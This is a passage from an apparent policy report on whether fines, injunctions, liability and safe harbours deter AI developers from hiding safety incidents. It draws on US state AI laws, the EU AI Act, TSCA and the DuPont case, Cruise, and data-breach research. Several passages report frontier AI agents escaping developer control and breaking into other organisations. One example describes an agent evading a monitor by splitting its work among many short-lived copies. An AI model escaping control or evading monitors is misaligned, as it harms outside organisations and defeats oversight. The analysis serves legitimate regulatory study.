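No penalty for failing to report an AI safety incident is publicly known in any of the four jurisdictions. The New York and Illinois duties have not begun. California officials considered the Hugging Face breach, the most prominent case, not reportable, which ruled out a penalty. An earlier complaint concerned a different duty. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating S.B. 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI denied this, relying on a narrower reading of the framework.

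The EU has gone further. In October 2026 the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had reached the internet and broken into other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December.

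The companies have a serious defence because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting whether the Act applied to the incidents. One answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Another difficulty is that the Commission's power to fine AI developers began on 2 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had announced their first incidents. A case based on what the companies did after that date, including how they answered the October requests, would be stronger.

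Even a successful case may take a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for withholding data from researchers. Bloomberg noted that an AI case might also strain relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

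### Lawsuits by private parties

New York's and Illinois's AI laws state that they do not create a private right to sue. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty under California's S.B. 53, but, as Wilson Sonsini points out, the law has no such statement about private suits. That omission alone does not let anyone sue over a missing report, because California courts look for clear evidence that the legislature intended to create a private right. But it does make it easier to use the Unfair Competition Law, which private plaintiffs can invoke if they have lost money or property.

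Nonprofit groups are testing that law against AI developers. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

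The plaintiffs can probably meet the requirement of lost money or property if they have put enough resources into the problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet it by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The remedy the nonprofits seek is a bigger obstacle. Private plaintiffs can obtain injunctions and restitution under this law but not damages or civil penalties, and courts can decline cases that would require them to act as the regulator of an industry. An order to stop developing frontier models would be an extreme use of the law, and the judge would have to specify which work must stop clearly enough for the order to be enforceable by contempt.

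A nonprofit could seek a much smaller remedy, such as an order requiring a developer to file a missing incident report. It would have trouble showing that the missing report harmed it, because these reports are confidential and it would never have received one. Citizens for a Better Environment at least had a right to see the chemical reports it sued over. A nonprofit would have less trouble showing harm if it sued over a safety framework or transparency report, which developers must publish.

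### Sanctions in the pending proposals

The RAISE Act 2.0 would make fines grow with each day of delay. PYMNTS reports that the New York bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. In the example of the March escape, a developer that stayed silent for 60 days would risk $60 million instead of $1 million. The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even one with little revenue.

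The main federal bills concentrate on keeping dangerous models off the market. A December comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford found that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all let the government block such models and would leave stronger state laws in place. This power can also help an agency obtain information, particularly under the MONITOR Act, because a developer that needs approval has a strong incentive to answer questions. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that rule had applied in July, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI under it and demanded OpenAI's records in the lawsuit.

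Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model much harder. According to Baker Botts, the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The Hugging Face breach would have justified an order only if the department could show a near-term risk of far greater harm.

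*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under the draft, the court would also owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The ordinary four-part test requires a judge to weigh both harms. Calvin also objects that the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, so such an order would probably be harder to obtain than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since said that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

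## Whether the remedies deter non-disclosure

A developer that cares only about money will report only if *p* × *S* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability that officials discover the non-disclosure, *S* is the sanction that follows and *G* is the gain from not reporting. Companies also obey rules out of habit, principle or fear of scandal, but the condition shows how far penalties alone can deter non-disclosure.

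### What each penalty deters

Suppose that reporting a flaw would cost a developer $100 million by delaying a release. California's maximum penalty of $1 million can't deter this developer even if it is certain to be caught, because it would pay $1 million to save $100 million. Adding the maximum first-violation penalties in New York and Illinois brings the total to only $3 million.

The daily fines in New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would reach $365 million after a year of non-disclosure. They would deter the developer if its chance of being caught were above about 27% ($100 million divided by $365 million). The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the developer if that chance were above about 7%.

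Courts and agencies rarely impose the maximum, so the last column assumes a third of it.

| Sanction | Maximum | Detection needed at the maximum | Detection needed at a third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | Never deters | Never deters |
| California, New York and Illinois, first violations | $3 million | Never deters | Never deters |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), a year's silence | $365 million | 27% | 82% |
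| EU, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | 7% | 20% |

Daily fines also deter little at first. At $1 million a day, the total doesn't exceed $100 million until after the hundredth day, so a developer that planned to withhold information for two months and then report it would gain even if it were certain to pay.

Many reports cost far less than $100 million. A report to Cal OES is short and confidential, and Cal OES cannot delay a release. If the report costs $100,000 in staff time and legal advice, California's maximum penalty deters silence once the chance of detection passes 10%. That maximum may be enough for routine reports, but it is too low for a report that would give a board, a customer or a regulator a reason to stop the release. The AI Office can restrict a model, so an honest report to it may cost a developer more than the same report to Cal OES. The European fine is larger, but it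 may also have to outweigh a larger gain from silence.

The figures for one incident understate the risk to a developer that hides many. If each of ten hidden incidents has an independent 5% chance of coming to light, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Investigators who then obtain the company's logs may find the other nine. If they do, each incident has an effective detection probability of 40%, which is high enough for the full daily fines to deter non-disclosure, although 5% is not.

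### What reputation and liability add

Being caught can cost a company more than the fine. In the $100 million example, if the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the other losses would have to exceed $499 million to make non-disclosure unprofitable on average.

Lost customers may not supply that much. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) studied debit card sales at 302 stores of the American retailer Home Depot for 20 weeks around September 2014, when it acknowledged that criminals had stolen 56 million of its customers' card numbers. They compared 188 stores where customers could easily switch, because the main competitor, Lowe's, had a store within three miles, with the other 114. If customers had punished Home Depot, sales should have fallen more where Lowe's was close, but the study found no sign that they did. The sales estimate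 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 9%, so it could have missed a considerable fall. The number of visits, measured more precisely, did not fall either. The comparison could not detect a loss that hit all the stores equally.

Investors react more visibly. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites a study in which companies' share prices fell by 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. It also cites research on an American inventory of toxic releases, which found that the companies whose shares fell most after the first disclosures later cut their emissions most.

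Frontier developers sell to businesses with security teams, which may react more strongly than consumers when a supplier is caught hiding an incident. But only the extra damage from being caught hiding it deters concealment, because the incident itself would hurt the company's reputation whenever it became public. Confidential reporting strengthens this deterrent, because a developer that reports privately avoids the reputational damage it would risk by hiding the incident.

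Liability gives developers a better reason to fix a flaw than to report it. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident for which the developer would owe $2 billion, and a repair cuts the chance to 2%. The repair saves the developer an expected $160 million, whether or not it reports the flaw. If a rival's model has the same flaw and causes an accident, the rival is liable for the damage.

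### Whether each day of silence is a new violation

The $1 million cap would matter much less if each day of non-disclosure were a separate violation. The maximum penalty for a year of non-disclosure in California would then be $365 million, the same as under the RAISE Act 2.0.

In US chemicals law, for example, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires a company that learns of a substantial risk from a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. The duty continues until the company reports the risk or knows that the agency already has the information. The Act counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

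The EPA used this rule against DuPont, which made Teflon with a chemical called PFOA. In 1981 DuPont obtained blood samples showing that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies. The EPA learned of the samples in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, and filed a complaint in 2004. In its memorandum on the settlement, the EPA calculated that the maximum penalty for not reporting those samples alone was $183.8 million, based on 7,204 days at $25,000 or $27,500 a day.

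The EPA did not expect to collect the maximum penalty. Federal civil penalties usually have a five-year time limit, and if a judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have fallen to $16.6 million. If the judge had decided that DuPont's failure to disclose did not directly disrupt the agency's work, the EPA's penalty policy would have divided the daily amount by 30, giving $6.1 million. DuPont was ready to argue that the samples merely confirmed animal data it had already submitted, and that no judge had imposed the full daily maximum for this violation.

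DuPont settled the case in December 2005 for a penalty of $10.25 million and $6.25 million of environmental projects. EPA officials called it the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained. The Los Angeles Times reported in *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* that the maximum for all the charges was about $300 million, so the penalty was about 3% of the maximum. The delay reduced the deterrent further, because at a discount rate of 7% a year, a company deciding in 1981 whether to report would have valued a $10.25 million penalty in 2005 at about $2 million.

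The fine may still have influenced other companies. The EPA wrote that it had received significantly more reports of substantial risk since its first complaint. It gave no figures, however, and growing public attention to PFOA could explain some of the increase. The case also shows how one discovery can lead to others. During the negotiations DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which the EPA found three more studies that it thought DuPont should have reported.

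The state AI laws have no clause like TSCA's. They set a deadline for reporting an incident, and a court could easily decide that the violation is complete when the deadline passes. New York and Illinois impose $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, which suggests that their legislatures deliberately left out a daily penalty for incidents. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty payable to it, and a court would have to decide whether that year starts at the missed deadline or when officials find out. If it starts at the deadline, a developer could escape the penalty by hiding the incident until the year is over.

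### Why a court order adds little deterrence

An injunction to file a missing report requires only what the developer already owed. Suppose that an injunction were the only remedy, and that officials who discovered an incident always did so in time to force the $100 million delay. A developer certain of being caught would lose $100 million whether or not it reported. With a 20% chance of being caught, it would lose $20 million on average by staying silent, which is $80 million less than by reporting. An injunction alone would therefore not deter silence at any probability of detection below 100%.

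A declaratory judgment is weaker still, because it does not even require the report, and it mainly deters a repeat of the same omission.

Contempt adds a sanction only for a developer that defies a court order. A developer that stays silent until a judge orders it to report, and then complies, will never pay a contempt fine. If the injunction also covers future incidents, however, hiding the next one would be contempt as well as a statutory violation, and in a federal court the fine could exceed the statute's cap. A company under such an injunction therefore has more reason to report than competitors that are not.

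A company can also easily avoid the publicity of a lawsuit by filing its report when the Attorney General first calls. States could still create publicity by publishing the name of every company that reported late, without describing the incident.

### Why the market does not force disclosure

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that companies will disclose without any legal duty. For example, ten sellers might each have a product with a different safety score from 1 to 10. Every seller knows its score and can prove it, and buyers know this. Buyers first assume that a silent seller's product is average, at 5.5, so sellers with scores of 6 or more publish them. The average among the remaining sellers is 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst product is silent, and buyers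 can infer its score.

The argument fails when buyers cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analysed companies that may or may not have tested their products. A company with a bad result can then stay silent, and buyers cannot distinguish it from one that never tested.

Suppose that the harm a product causes is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that half of all companies have tested, and that buyers cannot tell whether a silent company has tested. Buyers will correctly treat a silent company's product as having an average harm of about 59. Companies that found less harm than that will publish, and those that found more, about 41% of the companies that tested, will say nothing. Companies that never tested also suffer, because buyers treat their products as worse than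 the true average of 50. If nine in ten companies test, the average harm buyers assume from silence rises to about 76, and about 24% of the companies that tested stay silent. Unravelling is complete only when buyers know that every company has tested.

The public knows that frontier developers test their models, but not what they test for or what happens during testing. If a developer announces no incidents in a quarter, there may have been none, or it may have hidden them. A developer with a clean record cannot easily prove it, since no test can show that an incident did not occur. Disclosure also gives rivals details they can learn from, a disadvantage that the sellers in Grossman's model did not face.

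Unravelling also depends on buyers caring enough about the information to change what they buy. Customers have less reason to avoid a developer that doesn't disclose safety information when most of the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, was not buying the model that broke into its systems.

A regulator that approves releases, as the MONITOR Act proposes, could discourage silence by treating an unanswered question as bad news, as the buyers in Grossman's model do.

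### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company that must disclose what it knows about its product's risks has less reason to investigate them. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes good results and hides bad ones. Testing is therefore worth more to the company than if it had to publish both, so more companies test.

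Suppose a test costs $2 million and is equally likely to produce good or bad news. Good news would raise profits by $10 million, and published bad news would lower them by $9 million. If the company must disclose the result, the test brings in an average of $0.5 million before its cost, so the company does not run it and the public learns nothing. If the company may hide bad news, the test brings in an average of $5 million before its cost, so the company runs it and the public has a 50% chance of learning good news.

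Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandatory rule gives buyers all the information that companies have, but a voluntary rule gives companies more reason to acquire it. The choice makes no difference under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was, because buyers expect full compensation and do not need to know the risk. That result is less useful for AI, where it is unclear who would be liable and many victims would not be customers. The analysis also assumes that the government can find out what a company knows through subpoenas and testimony under oath.

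A company with a duty to test cannot avoid bad news by declining to look for it. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require disclosure. In practice, the rules omit important tests. American bicycle makers had to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and had no duty to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers had to test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for poisonous smoke.

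The history of American chemicals law fits the theory. The 1976 Act required companies to report known risks but generally did not require them to look for any. According to Creager, in *To Test or Not to Test*, its supporters had hoped that new rapid laboratory tests would be used to screen chemicals for cancer risk, but the final law did not require them. In 2005 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies did not have to test new chemicals unless the EPA issued a specific rule, and generally did not test them voluntarily. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) argued that environmental law made matters worse by penalising companies with extra regulation when they investigated. Fear of disclosure and the cost of the tests would each lead to less testing, and these findings do not separate the two.

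Frontier developers have stronger reasons to test than chemical companies had, because the same evaluations help them improve their products. They are more likely to neglect work with no commercial use, such as searching old logs for unnoticed incidents. A company that monitors poorly also postpones its reporting deadlines, because it discovers incidents later. The EU's Code requires signatories to evaluate their models and look for incidents, while California lets each large developer decide how much testing its safety framework requires.

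### The EPA's amnesty for late filers

By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies held old studies they should have reported. Companies had told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files, according to the notice the EPA (1991) published that February. The agency kept its reading of the law but offered a one-time programme in which companies would audit their own files and report what they found in return for limited penalties. The EPA later recorded that it had settled with 123 companies by 1996, and that the most any of them paid was $1 million.

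The programme shows that companies can leave a large backlog of information unreported even under a law with heavy daily fines, and that they will come forward if they know the maximum they will pay. Some information still went unreported. DuPont took part and settled in October 1996, but the EPA did not receive the 1981 blood samples until Bilott sent them more than four years later.

The amnesty also weakened a later case against DuPont. The EPA had explained the amnesty's terms in notices, letters and amendments over five years. When the agency accused DuPont of concealing that PFOA had contaminated drinking water, DuPont replied that the amnesty had waived enforcement for reports of that kind. The judge said she had great difficulty making sense of the documents, and the EPA recognised that it might recover nothing on that charge. A state that offers AI developers an amnesty for old incidents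 would need to put the terms in one document, including which incidents are covered and a fixed end date.

Reports are of little use if nobody reads them. The EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices about chemical risks and had sent over 900 of them to other parts of the agency. Cal OES, which has no deadline for reviewing an AI incident report, could develop a similar backlog if the legislature extended reporting to near misses without adding staff.

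### Cruise's incomplete crash report

Losing its permission to operate hurt the self-driving car company Cruise far more than its fines did. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A federal order required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but Cruise's report left out the dragging.

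California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. The fines came later and were small, about $2.1 million in total. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause.

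A company of Cruise's size could have treated $2.1 million as an ordinary expense, but not a suspension. Of the four AI regimes, only the EU's allows anything like a suspension.

Cruise committed a crime by filing a false report, but a frontier developer that files nothing makes no false statement. Lawmakers could change this by requiring an officer to certify every three months that the company had reported every incident it knew of. A company could then hide an incident only if an officer signed a false document, and the officer's personal liability might deter non-disclosure more than a penalty on the company would. The RAISE Act 2.0 goes part of the way by requiring a senior officer to certify filings.

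### Laws on data breaches

The best statistical evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from laws that require companies to report the loss or theft of personal data. By the end of 2009, 45 American states had adopted one, at different times. Romanosky and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect on identity theft. They collected the identity thefts that consumers in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission in every half-year from 2002 to 2009, for a total of 800 observations. They then compared reports before and after each law, controlling for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

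One study found that state data breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier draft, with data to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. The estimate therefore depends on the period, but a modest reduction is plausible, even though some penalties were tiny. The maximum was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida. A simple deterrence calculation would have predicted that many companies would ignore such laws.

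The study cannot show how much of the reduction came from companies improving their security, because consumers who receive a notice can also freeze their credit or cancel a card. A confidential AI incident report to an agency doesn't give the public a chance to protect itself, so any benefit has to come from action by the developer, the agency or the rivals it warns.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates the effects of the laws' provisions separately, comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path until then. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Notices to consumers and a right to sue had small effects. This supports the decision by California, New York and Illinois to send AI incident reports to public officials, although the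 data breach regulators were dealing with a common and familiar crime.

Kesari also found that requiring companies to report breaches that posed little risk was followed by about 4% more identity theft, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's concern about excessive reporting. But narrow definitions of a reportable breach also did damage. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the key. Kesari found that complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, as Wei and Heim report. The injury requirement in the state AI laws leaves a similar gap.

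The number of reported incidents would be a poor measure of how well the AI laws work. A disclosure law raises the number of reported breaches even if breaches become rarer, so Romanosky and colleagues did not use that number. Cal OES's first annual summaries may likewise show more incidents only because companies have begun to report them.

### Mandatory and voluntary channels in nine industries

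Wei and Heim compared nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. These industries generally require reports when somebody has died or suffered serious harm, and send them to a regulator that can act. Reports of near misses more often go through voluntary channels that do not punish the sender.

Both channels have produced a lot of information. One analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in the main US database of drug and medical device problems are ones the law requires manufacturers to file. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm and fewer than 1% had caused major harm, so a system limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, the state definitions will exclude most of the events that developers could learn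 from.

Vague mandatory disclosure rules make evasion easier. When US car makers were unsure which documents about defects they had to hand over, some denied that a defect existed or that it concerned safety, and gave investigators confusing answers. One manufacturer later voluntarily recalled its cars for the defect it had disputed. The terms "loss of control" and "materially increased" risk in the AI laws are vague enough to allow the same kind of evasion.

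Aviation's voluntary reporting system, the usual model for near misses, has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally cannot use a report against the person who sent it. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it to NASA within ten days will not lose a licence or pay a fine, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source and records it. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

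The Federal Railroad Administration set up a copy of the system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some of them left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, since the companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. The FAA also runs other reporting programmes with labour unions, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

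Aviation's reporting protection works for individuals who make mistakes, but a frontier developer's silence is more often a decision that benefits the company. A closer equivalent would let an engineer report a near miss to an independent body, with protection from both the employer and the regulator. The employer would not receive immunity for deciding to conceal.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting channels, with an independent board to investigate serious incidents. Each channel can supply information the others miss. In American aviation, at least ten smaller sources supplement the main database of collisions with wildlife, and reports from air traffic staff added information to 7% of its records. The drawback is fragmentation. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting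 requirements, some of which overlap, and AI already has four regimes although Congress has not passed anything.

### Safe harbours and accountability

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting instead of penalising silence. Suppose that $40 million of the $100 million cost in the first example comes from legal consequences that the report would trigger. If a safe harbour removes them, the developer gains only $60 million by staying silent. The EU's maximum fine would then deter non-disclosure when the chance of detection is above 4% instead of 7%, and a year of daily fines would do so above 16% instead of 27%. The $1 million cap would still never deter it, because the developer would gain more than that by avoiding a delay to the release.

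The small state penalties also leave regulators with little to offer companies in return for disclosure, since immunity from a $1 million penalty is worth at most $1 million. The EPA attracted 123 companies to its amnesty because they feared daily fines that ran into the millions. For safe harbours to work, a state would have to raise the penalty for concealment or offer protection from private lawsuits.

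Legal protection for incident reports appears to matter to the people who file them. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in lawsuits. Fear of litigation can also lead companies to write less down, which leaves investigators with fewer records to examine.

However, a developer that expects immunity has less reason to monitor its agents well. In 1994, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out a partial answer, a reduced fine for those who confess. Suppose failing to monitor carries a $50 million fine and a 20% chance of discovery, so the expected fine is $10 million. If the regulator charges $9 million to a company that comes forward, the company can expect to save $1 million by confessing, and its incentive to monitor hardly changes. Full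 immunity would reduce the expected fine to zero. A discount therefore preserves accountability better than immunity, although it has to be larger when confessing also damages the company in other ways.

Since the 1990s, the EPA has reduced fines for companies that find and report their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe a 75% cut in the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, with better terms for companies that find the violation through a systematic audit. The reduction does not cover repeated violations or serious harm. Critics pointed out that the policy did not bind the agency. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under it were relatively minor, which suggests that reduced fines alone do not bring out the information companies most want to hide.

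The case for protecting AI developers that report safety problems is strongest where nobody was hurt. A developer that promptly reports a near miss could receive immunity from penalties for the underlying failure and a guarantee that plaintiffs cannot use the report as evidence. Plaintiffs could still use the logs and testimony behind the report, so anyone later injured by the same flaw would not lose a claim. The safe harbour should exclude harm to outsiders, deliberate concealment and repeated failures. Without the last exclusion, a company could keep reporting the same weakness and never repair it.

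California could adopt this arrangement more easily than Illinois. Its legislature would mainly need to bar the Attorney General from using near-miss reports in penalty cases, while Illinois would also have to stop sending the reports to the office that brings those cases.

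## Trade secrets and constitutional limits on disclosure

Even with a safe harbour, a developer can argue that the information it must report is its property, which the government may not take without paying, or that the reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Both arguments are stronger against a duty to publish than against a duty to report confidentially to an agency. A duty to tell rivals raises separate difficulties.

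### Which safety information can be a trade secret

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects trade secrets without defining them, so the state's general test will probably apply, which requires that the information have commercial value and that reasonable efforts be made to keep it secret. Federal law uses nearly the same test.

Much of what a developer knows about safety can meet this test. Experts may need months to write questions that reliably measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and the questions no longer work if they end up in a model's training data. The design of a system for monitoring agents also has commercial value. Training details, such as the mix of data or the way the developer rewards good answers, are the clearest case, because a rival could copy them directly.

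Trade-secret law also covers knowledge of what does not work. If a developer spends $20 million learning that a safeguard fails, a rival that learns this for free avoids the expense. Knowledge of the failure can therefore be a trade secret, even though it is also what other developers most need to know.

The fact that an incident happened rarely qualifies as a trade secret. A company may gain a lot by hiding it, but the gain comes from avoiding embarrassment, lawsuits and regulation, not from knowledge that competitors could copy. The date of an escape, the harm it caused and whether staff were using the model internally are therefore unlikely to be protected, and they make up most of the information requested on the state forms. An account of how the model got past a monitor may reveal how the monitor works, but a developer can usually leave out those details. For example, it could report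 that an agent split its work among many short-lived copies without giving the activity level that triggers the monitor's alarm.

The existence of an unreleased model is a harder case. Courts protect product plans as trade secrets, and a rival that hears of a strong new model may bring forward its own release. But the model's existence stops being secret when the developer announces it, so a regulator could protect the secret by delaying publication for a few months.

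### How each recipient affects the secret

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a company loses its property right in a trade secret if it reveals the secret to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential. Whether the right survives disclosure therefore depends on who receives the secret and on what terms.

| Recipient | Legal effect | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
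| Regulator with a duty of confidence | The secret survives | Little loss unless the report leaks |
| Rival with a duty of confidence | The secret survives | The advantage over that rival largely disappears |
| Rival with no such duty | The secret ends | Any competitor may learn it |
| The public | The secret ends | Everyone may use it |

A confidentiality duty protects a developer less well against a rival than against an agency, because a rival's engineers cannot forget what they have read and misuse is hard to prove. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case for the second time because asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit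 Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). If developers had to share information with rivals, the owner would have to prove that a rival had misused information it received lawfully, which would be harder than proving what xAI alleged.

Publishing part of a trade secret need not destroy the value of the rest. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, noted that when a secret is a compilation of data, the owner may keep much or all of its value after the state releases a portion. A developer could similarly publish a model's result on a biological weapons test and keep the questions secret.

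### Redaction and records requests in the states

S.B. 53 lets developers redact only the documents they publish, namely their safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer may remove information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. The incident-reporting section contains no such right, so a developer cannot omit a required fact from its report to Cal OES because it is a trade secret.

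The state exempts those reports from its public records law, along with internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports. The legislature justified the exemption by finding that publicity could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention trade secrets in that finding. Cal OES must let only staff with a specific need to know see reports on internal use, and must omit from its annual summary anything that would compromise a trade secret.

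The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed redaction on wider grounds, including confidential information and the privacy of employees or customers (Klahre, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). The March 2026 amendments replaced that version with text modelled on California's. Developers can also rely on New York's Freedom of Information Law, which exempts trade secrets and business records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Illinois's records law similarly exempts information that a company claims is confidential when submitting it. It is hard to show that disclosing the bare fact of an incident would cause competitive harm, so these general exemptions protect incident reports less than a specific exemption like California's.

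### Who checks a redaction

No California official approves redactions before a developer publishes. If the Attorney General suspects that a developer removed more than necessary, the state can sue for failure to publish a compliant document, and a judge can compare the redacted and unredacted versions. But the Attorney General at first has only the developer's own description of what it removed. The requirement to keep the unredacted text for five years also helps less than it seems to, because the one-year limit on penalty suits may expire first.

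Illinois's independent auditors will provide a better check from 2028, because they could report that a redaction hid a failed test rather than a trade secret. In the EU, the AI Office can compare its nearly unredacted copy of a signatory's Model Report with anything the company publishes.

### Confidentiality under Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer could use the necessity test to resist a broad request for its training methods, but not to withhold the cause of a serious incident.

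The article does not stop authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings. The AI Office could therefore warn every developer about a shared flaw, as long as it did not reveal the reporting company's methods. The Commission and member states may send confidential information to regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

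Members of the public can request Commission documents under a separate EU regulation from 2001. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist who asked the Commission for a report on a dangerous incident could therefore argue that the public interest outweighs the company's commercial interests, an argument that California's exemption does not allow.

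### The federal rules and *Argus Leader*

Bills in Congress would send incident reports to federal agencies, where two laws would govern their secrecy. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets and certain other business information unless the law authorises it. Violators face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. A company cannot sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

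The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information. Lower courts had long treated such information as confidential only if there was proof that its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Under that test, a South Dakota newspaper won at trial in its suit for Department of Agriculture data on how much each store received in food stamps. The Supreme Court reversed in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

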